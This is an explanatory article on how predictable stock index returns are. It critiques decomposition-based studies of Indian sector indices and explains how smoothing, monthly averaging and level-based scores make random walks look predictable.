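These results are for individual companies, and a forecast for an index may not do as well. Companies whose shares moved more closely with the market were harder to predict. An index can also look more predictable than it is, because some of its shares may not have traded in the last few seconds, leaving their latest prices stale.

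Predictability can be substantial over seconds, is close to zero over days and months, and may increase again over years if a slow predictor exists. The usual claim that short horizons are harder therefore applies to horizons between a day and a few months, where order flow is no longer informative and the effects of slow predictors have had little time to add up.

### Forecasting the size of a move

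Because volatile days cluster, a forecaster can partly predict the size of tomorrow's return without knowing its direction. One simple method is to keep a running estimate of the daily variance and update it after each return, with a weight of, say, 94% on the old estimate and 6% on the square of the latest return. Suppose the estimated volatility is 1% and the index then rises or falls by 4%. In either case, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 16, or 1.9 squared percentage points, so the volatility forecast rises to about 1.4%.

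Competition among traders doesn't remove this pattern the way it would remove a pattern in direction, because traders who expect a big move tomorrow still don't know whether to buy or sell the index. They can buy options, contracts that are worth more when prices swing widely, but that mainly raises the price of options and doesn't necessarily make the index less volatile.

Volatility is also much easier to estimate than drift. The average yearly return over 25 years depends only on the first and last levels of the index, so daily data are no better for estimating it than annual data. For the illustrative index, the estimated drift has a standard error of 16%/√25, or 3.2 percentage points, which is large compared with a true drift of 8%. Volatility depends on the size of the moves in between, and 25 years of daily data contain about 6,300 of them. If volatility were constant, the standard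 error of its estimate would be less than 0.2 percentage points.

Volatility forecasts help a little in predicting direction. *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 2006) showed that the sign of a return is forecastable if volatility is forecastable and the expected return is not zero. Suppose the expected monthly return is always 0.67%. In a calm month with a volatility of 3%, the chance of a rise is 59%. In a turbulent month with a volatility of 8%, it is 53%, because the same drift is smaller relative to the shocks.

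Both probabilities are above 50%, so the best guess is a rise in either month, and a volatility forecast alone would never change that guess. It can only improve the stated probability. Forecasters can measure this improvement with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a rise counts as 1 and a fall as 0. If half of all months were calm and half turbulent, knowing which was coming would improve the score by about 0.3% compared with always stating the average probability of 56%.

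The gain is smaller still over a day, when the drift is tiny compared with the shocks. Over a year the drift matters more, but today's volatility predicts the year's average poorly. Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, tried the approach on stock markets in several developed countries and reported "some success" by the Brier score and similar measures.

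## Sector studies that split an index into trend, season and randomness

Monthly returns on a broad index are close to unforecastable, but some sectors might be easier to forecast than others. Sen and Datta Chaudhuri (2016) proposed a way to identify them in *Decomposition of Time Series Data of Stock Markets* and tried it on the index of the Indian auto sector. They then applied the method to small caps and consumer durables, and later to information technology (IT), capital goods, healthcare and fast-moving consumer goods (FMCG), such as soap and packaged food. Sen's *A Robust Analysis and Forecasting Framework for the Indian Mid Cap Sector* extended it to medium-sized companies.

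### How the decomposition works

In most of these studies, the starting point is the average of an index's daily values in each month. The method splits every monthly figure into parts that add up to it:

index = trend + season + random part

The small-cap index in December 2011, when it averaged 5,800 points, shows how each part comes about.

The trend is a centred 12-month moving average. For December 2011 it is 6,849 points, the average of the months from June 2011 to June 2012, with half weight on each June so that every calendar month counts equally. Because the average includes the six months after December, nobody could have known the trend at the time. The calculation needs six months of data on either side, so the first and last six months have no trend, which leaves 60 of the 72 months between January 2010 and December 2015.

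To estimate the seasonal component, the software averages the gaps between the index and the trend for each calendar month. In the five usable Decembers, the gaps were 220, −1,049, 748, −168 and 212 points, an average of −7. The software then shifts all twelve monthly averages by the same amount so that they sum to zero. This changes December's average from −7 to −31, which becomes the seasonal value for every December.

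The random part is what remains after subtracting the trend and the season from the index. For December 2011 it is 5,800 − 6,849 + 31 = −1,018 points, or −17.6% of the index. "Remainder" is a more neutral name, because the calculation shows only that the trend and the season did not account for it. The procedure would split even a pure random walk into a trend, a season and a remainder.

### From a large remainder to a speculative sector

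Sen and Datta Chaudhuri expect an index dominated by its trend and season to be easier to forecast, because they regard the random part as unforecastable. In *A Framework for Predictive Analysis of Stock Market Indices* (2016), a longer study of the auto sector, they add that investors can use sectors with a dominant random part "for pure speculative gains". They call such sectors speculative in several papers.

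Sen and Datta Chaudhuri never set a threshold for "dominant", and their use of the word varies. In their first auto paper, they call the effect of the random part "very minor" when they discuss the results, but they call the random part itself "very dominant" in the conclusion.

The trend dominates every index Sen and Datta Chaudhuri study. In *A Time Series Analysis-Based Forecasting Framework for the Indian Healthcare Sector* (2017), it averages 100.35% of the index, and they conclude that it is the most important component. But a year's average of index levels nearly always lies close to those levels, so this figure would be near 100% for almost any index and doesn't make the next month's return easier to forecast.

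Sen and Datta Chaudhuri tested the hypotheses that small caps have a stronger random component than consumer durables and that consumer durables have a stronger seasonal component. They expressed each component as a percentage of the index, plotted the two sectors' curves on the same chart, and judged by eye which curve swung more widely. They found that both hypotheses held, but gave no figure for either difference.

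### Recomputing the small-cap verdict

The paper prints the monthly values in full, so anyone can measure the difference. One way is to divide each month's remainder by that month's index, square the percentages, average them and take the square root. The result, called the root mean square, gives the typical size of the remainder, with extra weight on large values.

For small caps, the 60 squared percentages add up to 2,716. Their average is 45.3, and the square root of that is 6.7%. For durables, the sum is 2,383, the average 39.7 and the root 6.3%. The durables table misprints the remainder for May 2012 as 518, when the correct value from the other columns is 6,500 − 6,361 − 88 = 51. Correcting this lowers the durables figure to 6.2%.

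The small-cap remainder was larger, but only by half a percentage point. It was larger in 31 of 60 months, and almost the entire gap comes from November 2011, December 2011 and August 2013. Without those months, the remainder is 6.0% in both sectors. Excluding months chosen to close the gap is not a fair test, but it shows how few observations the conclusion depends on.

The other papers allow the same check. *An Investigation of the Structural Characteristics of the Indian IT Sector* (Sen and Datta Chaudhuri, 2016) covers IT and capital goods from January 2009 to April 2016. The healthcare paper and *A Predictive Analysis of the Indian FMCG Sector* (Sen and Datta Chaudhuri, 2017) cover 2010 to 2016 and give the standard deviation of the remainder, which nearly equals its root mean square because the remainder averages close to zero.

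| Sector | Typical remainder, % of index | Typical seasonal part, % of mean level |
|---|---|---|
| Capital goods | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Small caps | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Consumer durables | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| IT | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Autos | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Healthcare | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| FMCG | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The studies document, month by month, how far each sector strayed from its own yearly average. Small caps strayed about twice as far as FMCG did.

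However, capital goods had a larger remainder than small caps, and the gap is wider when both are measured over the same 60 months (7.7% against 6.7%). Sen and Datta Chaudhuri do not call capital goods speculative, though it would be more speculative than small caps if a large remainder were what made a sector so. They note that the sector's remainder is generally stronger than its seasonal part, and interpret the sector as a reflection of India's economic growth.

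In the same paper, they argue that Indian IT depends on the world economy, partly because the levels of the IT index and the Dow Jones average have a correlation of 0.945. Two indices that both rise over seven years will usually have a high correlation in levels, even if their monthly returns are unrelated, so the figure is weak evidence of a link.

### The seasonal patterns

Sen and Datta Chaudhuri expected durables to be seasonal because Indians tend to buy air conditioners and refrigerators in the summer months of April and May, and televisions during the autumn festivals. They reported that durables had "much bigger" seasonal swings than small caps.

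The printed values imply the reverse, with a stronger seasonal component for small caps than for durables. The root mean square of the twelve seasonal values is 196 points for small caps, or 2.4% of the mean level of 8,018 over the 60 usable months, and 143 points for durables, or 2.0% of 7,131. As a percentage of the index, the seasonal component also had a wider range for small caps (−6.8% to 4.6%) than for durables (−4.6% to 4.2%).

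Neither sector's seasonal pattern is larger than chance would produce. Each seasonal value is the average of only five gaps between the index and its trend, and a typical gap was about 7% of the index. If the gaps in different years are roughly independent, averaging five of them gives a typical value of 7%/√5, or about 3%, even when there is no seasonal effect. The seasonal patterns in both sectors are smaller than that.

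A real seasonal pattern should also hold when the data change slightly. To look for changes over time, Sen and Datta Chaudhuri repeated the decomposition with data from 2010 to 2014 and from 2011 to 2015. The two windows share four of their five years, yet the October seasonal value for small caps fell from 319 points to 19. For durables, the November value fell from 226 to 42, and the June value from 146 to −57. An investor who bought small caps every September to profit from the October pattern would have relied on an effect that almost disappeared when 2015 replaced 2010 in the data.

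People buy more televisions during the festivals, but traders expect this, so competition among them should move the expected gain into the share price before the season starts. Sales can therefore be strongly seasonal without causing a seasonal pattern in returns.

Sen and Datta Chaudhuri concluded instead from the two windows that the structure of both indices had not changed, that the random part was "not significant" and that both sectors were suitable for "robust forecasting". They added the trend to the season in each window and compared the sums for July 2011 to June 2014, the months for which both decompositions provide a trend. The sums differed by less than 5% in every month.

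The two windows were almost certain to give similar results, because the trend over those months depends only on prices between January 2011 and December 2014, and both windows contain all of them. The two trends are therefore identical apart from rounding, for any index. Only the seasonal component can differ, and it is small relative to the level of the index. An index generated by coin tosses would usually pass this test too. The conclusion also conflicts with the rest of the paper, which treats the random component of small caps as dominant.

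### Forecasts one month ahead

The forecasts in these papers are their best evidence of how hard a sector is to predict. Sen and Datta Chaudhuri held back the last year of data, 2015 in the earlier papers and 2016 for healthcare and FMCG. They then forecast the index for each month of that year, using models fitted to all the data up to the previous month.

The sector studies used two standard forecasting methods. Holt-Winters estimates an index's level, slope and seasonal pattern, updates the estimates after each observation, and extends them into the future. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) forecasts the next change from recent changes and recent forecast errors, and software chooses how many of each to include.

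Sen and Datta Chaudhuri describe many of their results as highly accurate because the errors are a small percentage of the index, but they did not compare these errors with those of the no-change forecast. For small caps in January 2015, the no-change forecast's error is the month's rise of 222 points divided by the actual value of 11,294, or 2.0%. The twelve monthly absolute errors average 2.57%. The table compares the published averages with the no-change forecast for every sector that the papers tested in this way.

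| Sector and year | Holt-Winters | ARIMA | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autos, 2015 | 3.80% | 2.41% | 2.53% |
| Small caps, 2015 | 5.36% | 3.13% | 2.57% |
| Consumer durables, 2015 | 4.55% | 3.59% | 3.73% |
| Healthcare, 2016 | 4.46% | 4.04% | 3.09% |
| FMCG, 2016 | 3.66% | 3.67% | 3.53% |

Holt-Winters was less accurate than the no-change forecast in all five sectors. Holt-Winters starts from roughly the latest level and adds an estimated slope and seasonal effect, and both estimates are noisy. In August 2015 the small-cap index stood at 11,578. Holt-Winters forecast a rise to 12,233 for September, but the index fell to 10,764. The no-change forecast also missed the fall, but its error was 7.6%, compared with 13.7% for Holt-Winters.

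ARIMA's errors were larger than those of the no-change forecast in three sectors, but 5% smaller for autos and 4% smaller for durables. Twelve forecasts are too few to tell such small advantages from luck. Part of the advantage may also come from the use of monthly averages. If an index climbs during January, it ends the month above its January average, so February's average is likely to be higher than January's. On a pure random walk, this gives successive changes in the monthly average a correlation of about 0.25, enough to cut the typical forecast error by about 3%. Investors could not profit from this effect, because they cannot buy at last month's average once the month is over.

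For FMCG, from July to December 2016, the software selected a version of ARIMA that uses no past changes or past errors and so forecasts no change. The forecast for July, for example, was June's value of 8,453. Sen and Datta Chaudhuri call the method highly accurate, say its short horizon let it catch the changing pattern of the index, and observe that the forecasts "exactly followed the pattern" of the actual values. The forecasts followed that pattern one month late, because each one repeated the previous month's value.

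The forecasts also give little reason to think that small caps are harder to predict than durables. ARIMA and the no-change forecast both had smaller errors for small caps, and only Holt-Winters had larger ones. But smaller errors don't prove that small caps were more predictable. The error of a no-change forecast is the size of the month's move, so errors of 2.57% for small caps and 3.73% for durables mean that the small-cap index moved less in 2015.

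Comparing each model with a no-change forecast is fairer. ARIMA's average error was 22% larger than the no-change forecast's for small caps and 4% smaller for durables. Sen and Datta Chaudhuri expected a difference in this direction, but one year of data is very weak evidence.

The size of the remainder did not predict the size of the forecast errors. FMCG had the smallest remainder of the seven sectors, but its no-change error in 2016 was larger than that of small caps in 2015. This comparison is imperfect because the test years differ. Autos and small caps, however, were tested in the same year and had almost the same no-change error, although the small-cap remainder was about one and a half times as large.

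### Forecasts up to a year ahead

The papers also contain forecasts for all twelve months of the test year, made at the end of the previous December. The natural baseline is a forecast that the index stays at its December level all year.

| Sector and year | Holt-Winters | ARIMA | December's level held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autos, 2015 | 10.99% | 6.77% | 2.56% |
| Small caps, 2015 | 10.62% | 2.37% | 2.18% |
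| Consumer durables, 2015 | 7.58% | 8.46% | 11.46% |
| Healthcare, 2016 | 17.73% | 3.92% | 7.71% |
| FMCG, 2016 | 3.86% | 5.89% | 5.90% |

Sen and Datta Chaudhuri report a 2.37% error for ARIMA on the small-cap index, the lowest they report for that index with any method, and call the model an excellent framework for forecasting it. ARIMA forecast 11,030 for January, 11,018 for February, 11,015 for March and 11,014 for every month after that. These forecasts are almost flat, and using December's value of 11,072 for every month would have been slightly more accurate.

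Sen and Datta Chaudhuri also describe the same small-cap index differently depending on which model's results they are explaining. To explain why Holt-Winters missed by 18% to 23% between September and December 2015, they wrote that the index had "behaved in a very unpredictable way". But they explained ARIMA's small errors for the same year by saying that the index had remained consistent, with no abrupt rises or falls. Holt-Winters had extended the steep rise of 2014 into a year when small caps barely rose, while ARIMA had predicted no further rise.

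For FMCG, the method that Sen and Datta Chaudhuri rank first has an average error of 1.39%. It forecasts the sum of the trend and the season, and they scored it against the actual sum instead of the index. The test therefore excluded the remainder, which they consider impossible to forecast. Measured against the index itself, the same forecasts for January to June 2016 were off by 4.8% on average. Assuming that the index stayed at its December level would have given an average error of 5.0%.

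At least one model clearly beat the baseline in durables, healthcare and FMCG. Durables rose by 26% from December 2014 to December 2015, so any method that extended the earlier rise had an advantage. In healthcare, which fell during 2016, ARIMA did well because it forecast a nearly flat line about 4% below December's level. These are the papers' most favourable results, and they are consistent with some predictability over a year.

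Even so, they amount to far fewer than 36 independent successes. All twelve forecasts for a sector start from the same month, so if the index rises early in the year and stays up, one correct guess about its direction counts almost twelve times. The most accurate method also varied by sector. Holt-Winters had the smallest error for durables and FMCG but missed by 17.73% in healthcare. In December 2015, an investor could not reliably tell which of the two models to trust for the coming year.

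## What the leftover of a decomposition measures

The sector studies treat the remainder as the part of an index that nobody can forecast. A simple check is to decompose a random walk the same way. A random walk has no seasons, and its changes cannot be forecast beyond their average drift. If the remainder measured irreducible error, the random walk's remainder would consist only of its monthly shocks.

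### One jump, twelve months of remainder

Suppose an index stands at 100 for years, jumps to 112 in a single month and stays there. The centred 12-month average climbs gradually from 100 to 112, starting six months before the jump. The remainder, which is the index minus this average, is −0.5 in the first of those months and falls by 1 a month. By the month before the jump it is −5.5, because the average has reached 105.5 while the index is still at 100. In the month of the jump the average is 106.5, so the remainder is 5.5, and it then shrinks by 1 a month to 0.5 five months later. The decomposition therefore counts one permanent move as twelve months of random variation, six of them before the jump.

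A random walk is a long sequence of such jumps, up and down and of different sizes. Leaving the seasonal step aside for now, its remainder in month t is therefore

[5.5 e(t) + 4.5 e(t−1) + … + 0.5 e(t−5) − 5.5 e(t+1) − 4.5 e(t+2) − … − 0.5 e(t+6)] / 12

where e(t) is the change in month t. The weights add up to zero, so a constant drift cancels out. Because the shocks are independent, the variance of the remainder is the sum of the squared weights times the variance of one monthly change. That sum is 2 × (0.5² + 1.5² + … + 5.5²)/144, or 0.993. If the index has a monthly volatility of 4.2%, the remainder also has a standard deviation of 4.2%.

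For a random walk, the remainder measures volatility. A random walk with a volatility of 8% has a remainder twice as large as one with a volatility of 4%, although neither is predictable. A predictable index can also have a large remainder. If an index repeated the same pattern every seven months, anyone who had noticed could forecast it perfectly, but most of the movement would end up in the remainder because neither a 12-month average nor a set of calendar-month effects can capture a seven-month cycle.

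Neighbouring remainders also share eleven of their twelve monthly changes, which gives them a correlation of 0.54. Irreducible errors can't be correlated from one month to the next, because they average zero whatever the forecaster knows, including the previous error.

Half of the remainder's variance comes from the latest six monthly changes and half from the next six. An analyst who forgets that the remainder depends on later changes can easily find a pattern that isn't there. On a finished chart of a random walk, the remainder has a correlation of −0.46 with the following month's change, so it seems to explain 21% of that change's variance. An investor couldn't use this to decide when to sell, because calculating the remainder requires the next six months' prices.

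### What monthly averages add

Most of the sector studies used monthly averages of daily values, and averaging creates a correlation between successive changes. If a daily random walk is averaged over blocks of two days, the change from the first block to the second consists of half of day 2's shock, all of day 3's and half of day 4's. The next change consists of half of day 4's shock, all of day 5's and half of day 6's. Both changes include half of day 4's shock, so they have a correlation of 1/6 even though the daily shocks are unrelated.

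The economist Holbrook Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages in a Random Chain*, solved the general case. For averages over m days, as Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, gives the result, the correlation between successive changes is

(m² − 1) / (2(2m² + 1))

When a random walk is averaged by month, successive changes in the averages have a correlation of 0.249 for a month of 21 trading days, and the correlation approaches 1/4 as the number of days grows. In the monthly averages that Sen and Datta Chaudhuri published for 2010 to 2015, successive percentage changes have a correlation of 0.27 for small caps and 0.29 for consumer durables. With 71 changes, the standard error is about 0.12, so both figures are within one standard error of the random-walk value.

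Averaging raises the correlation between neighbouring remainders of a random walk from 0.54 to about 0.66. The correlation for small caps is 0.71. The small-cap remainder was negative for twelve consecutive months, from June 2013 to May 2014. Such a run would be extraordinary if the remainders were unforecastable errors, but it is not unusual for a smoothed random walk.

The sizes of the two remainders also mostly reflect volatility. The monthly changes had a standard deviation of 5.9% for small caps and 5.6% for durables, a ratio of 1.05. The typical remainders were 6.7% and 6.2%, a ratio of 1.08. The decomposition therefore added almost nothing to what the standard deviations already showed.

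Monthly averages also make the no-change forecast too easy to beat. By the last day of a month, a forecaster knows the latest daily value, which predicts next month's average better than this month's average does. In simulations of daily random walks, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) found that using the month's last value instead of its average cut the typical error one month ahead by 27%. The last value also correctly predicted whether the monthly average would rise or fall 74% of the time.

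Averaging can make a series look predictable when it isn't. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* reports that, in forecasts of monthly average bilateral exchange rates, models using daily data significantly beat the month-average baseline in up to 80% of countries, but significantly beat the end-of-month baseline in less than 5%. ARIMA's small advantage for Indian autos and durables was against the month-average baseline, which is easier to beat. In *The Effect of Averaging Variables*, Watkins recommends avoiding the problem by using values from a fixed point in each period, such as its end.

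### Seasons and cycles created by the method

The seasonal step also produces a seasonal component from a random walk. Gaps between the index and its trend are uncorrelated when they are twelve months apart, because they depend on separate shocks. The average of five such gaps therefore has a fifth of the variance of one. With five usable years, chance alone gives the seasonal component about 20% of the detrended variance, more than the 13% for small caps or the 10% for durables. With twenty years, the figure would be 5%.

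Seasonal patterns that arise by chance also tend to look convincing. Subtracting a 12-month average from a random walk removes its slow waves, and a random walk contains little fast movement, so waves of about a year stand out most. Nearly two-thirds of the variance of a chance seasonal pattern comes from a single smooth wave with one high and one low each year. The small-cap pattern has roughly this shape, with weak months from February to May and strong ones from September to November. People could easily attribute such a pattern to budgets, monsoons or festivals even if it arose by chance.

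Statisticians have known for a century that smoothing can create waves. In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (1937), which expanded a Russian paper of 1927, Slutzky took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and replaced them with moving sums of ten digits. Neighbouring sums share nine digits, so their correlation is 0.9. Slutzky plotted a stretch of the sums next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves rise and fall in much the same way. The full series was much longer, so Slutzky could choose a stretch that fitted. The chart shows that chance can produce curves like business cycles, but it doesn't prove that chance causes the cycles themselves.

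Slutzky noted that Udny Yule's 1926 paper on "nonsense correlations" had come close to the same theme. Yule showed that two unrelated series often appear closely related if each accumulates its own shocks.

Fitting a straight line instead of a moving average doesn't help. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves a residual that appears to follow a cycle. The strongest wave has a period of 0.83 times the length of the sample, so six years of monthly data would show a cycle of about five years, and sixty years would show one of about fifty. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, also by Nelson and Kang, found that a straight line typically explains about 44% of the variance of a random walk with no drift, and that the usual tests are strongly biased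 towards finding a trend.

Sen and Datta Chaudhuri used classical decomposition. *Classical decomposition*, a section of a widely used forecasting textbook, describes the method as "not recommended" because much better methods now exist. In one of its examples, an index of orders for electrical equipment fell sharply in 2009. The moving average smoothed the fall too much, so part of the trend ended up in the remainder as a run of large negative values.

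Newer methods reduce this leakage by letting the trend bend faster or the seasons change over time. But as long as the trend is a smooth curve through both past and future values, a random walk will leave a correlated remainder. An analyst can't learn from a better smoother whether the index will return to the curve.

### Does the index return to its trend?

Whether the remainder has any value for forecasting depends on what a shock does to the index afterwards. Suppose the trend is a fixed line, and in each month the index lands at a random distance from it:

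Y(t) = a + bt + u(t)

Suppose the index follows a straight line that rises by b each month, plus independent deviations u with variance s². The change from one month to the next is b + u(t) − u(t−1), which has variance 2s². A forecaster who knows the line also knows last month's deviation, u(t−1), and should expect the index to return to the line. The best forecast of the change is therefore b − u(t−1), which has variance s². Predictability, the forecast's variance as a share of the variance of the change, is s²/(2s²), or 50%.

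If an index like this had the S&P 500's monthly volatility of 4.2%, its deviations would have a standard deviation of 3%. An investor who saw it 3% above the line would expect a fall of 3%, apart from the drift. If there were no drift, forecasts made this way would get the direction right about three times in four. Uncertainty would also not grow with the horizon. The five-year change would have a standard deviation of 4.2%, compared with 33% for a random walk with the same monthly volatility.

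In a random walk, a shock moves the trend itself, so the index has no fixed line to return to and only the drift in its next change can be forecast. Nelson and Kang accept detrending for a series that fluctuates around a fixed line, because the residuals are valid estimates of the temporary movements. Detrending a series that accumulates its shocks, however, produces spurious cycles.

Large random deviations around a fixed trend therefore make the next change easier to forecast, because the index has further to return to the trend. A large remainder would make a sector speculative, in the studies' sense of unforecastable, only if the shocks were permanent, and we can't tell from its size whether they are.

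Many cases fall in between, because deviations may take time to close. If a share φ of each deviation remains after a month, the monthly R² is (1 − φ)/2. With a φ of 0.9, half of a deviation disappears in about seven months and the monthly R² is 5%, the level that Campbell and Thompson considered too profitable to believe. With a φ of 0.98, half of a deviation takes almost three years to disappear and the monthly R² is 1%.

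Under the fixed-line model with independent deviations, successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5. The small-cap and durables indices have correlations of almost +0.3, so they clearly didn't return to the line each month. They could still have moved back towards it slowly. If φ were 0.9, the correlation would be only −0.05 before averaging, which is too small to detect in six years of data.

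### Permanent and temporary shocks

Most economists now think of a series as a mixture. In the version that Franses describes, the index is the sum of a random walk, whose shocks v are permanent, and independent temporary shocks w that disappear after one period. The variance of a change is Var(v) + 2Var(w), because each temporary shock counts once when it arrives and once when it leaves. The correlation between successive changes is

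−Var(w) / (Var(v) + 2Var(w))

Suppose permanent shocks have a standard deviation of 4% a month and temporary ones 1%. The variance of a monthly change is 16 + 2 = 18 squared percentage points, and the correlation between successive changes is −1/18, or about −0.06. A forecaster who could see the temporary shock separately would expect it to reverse and achieve an R² of 1/18, or 5.6%. A forecaster with only past prices can't tell how much of last month's change was temporary, so the best possible R² is 0.3%.

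In 1981 Stephen Beveridge and Charles Nelson showed how to split a much wider class of series into a permanent and a temporary part. As Cochrane and Sbordone (1988) explain in *Multivariate Estimates of the Permanent Components of GNP and Stock Prices*, the permanent part in each month is the best forecast of the index for the very distant future, minus the drift that will accumulate until then. The temporary part is the gap between the permanent part and that month's index. If today's index is 110 and the long-run forecast without drift is 107, then 3 points are temporary and a forecaster expects them to disappear.

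This trend uses only information available at the time, and it can jump from month to month. The method gives the right answer for a random walk. The best forecast for the distant future is today's level plus drift, so the permanent part is the index itself and the temporary part is zero. Classical decomposition of the same random walk leaves a remainder as large as a month's volatility. But in practice the Beveridge–Nelson split depends on a model for the long-run forecasts, so a poor model gives a poor split.

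Cochrane (1988), in *How Big Is the Random Walk in GNP?*, proposed a way to measure the permanent part without such a model. His method divides the variance of the change over k periods by k. The result is the same at every k for a random walk. If a series returns to a fixed trend, the result shrinks towards zero as k grows, because the variance of long changes stops growing. For a mixture of the two, it approaches the variance of the permanent shocks. In the example above, it falls from 18 over one month to 16.2 over a year and then slowly towards 16. Permanent shocks therefore account for 16/18, or 89%, of the monthly variance.

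Cochrane applied the measure to US national output and found much less persistence than earlier studies had. Those studies used simple models chosen to fit quarterly changes, and such models can miss a slow return to trend. Cochrane has since written on his website that one of his later papers answers the question about output better, but that the warning about simple models still holds.

To estimate the permanent part of stock prices, Cochrane and Sbordone used dividends as well as prices. If the ratio of dividends to prices always returns to a stable average, both must have the same permanent part. Dividends contain few temporary movements, so they give a cleaner estimate of that part. Its estimated variance was about half of what similar methods had found using prices alone. The result depends on the ratio returning to a stable average, and it concerns differences over roughly 20 to 30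 years, so it doesn't imply that anyone can forecast next month's return.

The measure is also imprecise, because even a long record contains few separate long periods. Cochrane and Sbordone give an approximate standard error of √(4k/3T) times the estimate, where T is the number of observations. With six years of monthly data and changes over twelve months, the standard error is 47% of the estimate. An estimate of 1 would be compatible with almost anything between a complete return to trend and shocks that keep growing after they arrive. The data in the sector studies cover far too short a period to show how much of a sector's movement was permanent.

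### Scores that rate a random walk as predictable

Researchers who build general-purpose forecasting models often score how predictable each series is. Many of these scores have the same flaw as judging an index by its level.

One common score is trend strength. *Potential periodic signals in blazars* (2026), an astronomy paper, writes out the formula:

1 − Var(remainder) / Var(trend + remainder)

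or zero if that is negative. *QuitoBench* (2026), a collection of test series for forecasting models, interprets a value near 1 as a trend that dominates the noise, and *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that economic and financial series often score close to 1.

A random walk also has a trend strength close to 1. Over n months, the variance of its level around the sample average is on average about n/6 times the variance of a monthly change. Over five years, the level's variance is therefore about ten times that of a monthly change, while the remainder's variance is at most about equal to it, so trend strength is about 0.9. Over twenty years it rises to about 0.98. The small-cap index's trend strength of 0.93 is therefore not evidence that anyone could have forecast its trend.

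The other popular score is spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the variance of a series is spread over waves of different frequencies. If p is each wave's share of the total variance, the entropy is −Σ p log p, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all frequencies, as in pure noise, and 0 when all the variance is in one wave. Many researchers report one minus the entropy and call it spectral predictability or forecastability.

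Slow waves dominate the level of a random walk, because a wave's average power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency. For ten years of daily values, this gives an entropy of about 0.23 and a predictability score of 0.77. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) classes series with an entropy below 0.25 as low-entropy and describes values near 0 as a sign of a more predictable series. The daily changes of the same random walk have a predictability score of only 0.06, and even that comes from chance unevenness in a finite sample.

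| Random walk, scored on | Levels | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trend strength, 5 years of monthly data | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Spectral predictability, 10 years of daily data | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Variance explained by the best forecast, 5 years of monthly data | 90% | 0% |

*Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes only the average before calculating the score, so for an index the score would describe the level. *It's TIME* (2026) also uses the original series. The first paper found that forecasts were more accurate where the score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.65 between score and error across 28 datasets. But it measured errors as a percentage of the level, and by that standard the no-change forecast of an index is excellent, since it typically misses by about 1% a day.

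Some versions of the score, including those in *AME-TS* (2026) and *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (Wang, Klee and Roos, 2025), remove a trend first. This helps little with a random walk, because removing a straight line leaves Nelson and Kang's long spurious wave, and the variance stays concentrated at low frequencies. Wang, Klee and Roos treat a score below 0.2 as a warning of low forecastability, and a detrended stock index would probably score above that.

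Wang, Klee and Roos used retail sales data, for which the absolute correlation between the score and forecast errors was about 0.9. A score for levels makes sense there because a shop needs to know the level of next week's sales, whereas an investor's return depends on the change in the index. They suggest comparing a series' score with that of white noise of the same length, but for the level of an index the right comparison is a random walk.

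A sounder definition of predictability still has this problem if researchers apply it to levels. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Feng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability as one minus the ratio of the smallest possible squared error to the variance, the same R² as for returns. For the small-cap index from July 2010 to June 2015, the no-change forecast explained 94% of the variance of the monthly level but none of the variance of the changes.

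The score that Feng and colleagues actually calculate is less likely to mislead. It measures how closely the waves in one stretch of history match those in the next, and subtracts a penalty if the two stretches have different averages. On a random walk with two stretches of equal length, the penalty is on average four times the variance within the later stretch, so the score will usually be zero. The score requires data from the later stretch, so it can show how hard a forecast was only afterwards.

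*Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series* (Shu and Lampos, 2026) tested two spectral scores on simulated series whose true predictability could be calculated. The scores did poorly on series without strong seasonality and failed to reflect how predictability changed with the horizon. Stock indices have weak seasonality at most, and their predictability depends heavily on the horizon. Calculating a spectral score on returns would avoid the false signal that comes from using the index level. But a flat spectrum would only show that returns have no linear relation to their own past, so a forecaster with other information might still predict them.

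## How to test whether a sector's returns are predictable

The first step is to convert the sector's index levels into returns, because predictability scores calculated from levels make even a random walk look predictable. The simplest tests use only the sector's own past returns. Other tests can detect nonlinear patterns or the effect of outside predictors, but each extra test is another chance to mistake luck for predictability.

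### Start with returns

The analyst should calculate monthly returns from the index's closing values on the last trading day of each month. Closing values avoid the false correlation that monthly averages create, but they may include prices that are days old if some shares rarely trade.

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) shows how accurate a forecast can look when it is judged on index levels instead of returns. The paper used data from 2006 to 2025 to forecast the S&P 500's next daily close, and tested the forecasts on 966 days. The no-change forecast, which uses today's close as the forecast for the next one, had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual closes, which is an R² of 99.5%. A random walk of the same length with no drift would typically give about 99.4%. But the no-change forecast predicts a return of zero every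 day, so it explains none of the variance in returns.

Sitaula and Opitz also tried five linear regressions and 24 designs of recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads a series one step at a time. On average, none of the 29 models did better than the no-change forecast, which had a typical error of 53.16 points. The best model had a typical error of 53.97 points.

Such errors also give an approximate R² for returns, because today's level is known and the error in tomorrow's level is therefore the same as the error in the predicted change. For the best network, the R² relative to the no-change forecast is 1 − (53.97/53.16)², or −3.1%, even though its forecasts had a correlation of 0.9972 with the actual levels. *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports an R² of 0.97 for one network, but a close-up of the chart shows the forecasts trailing the actual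 series.

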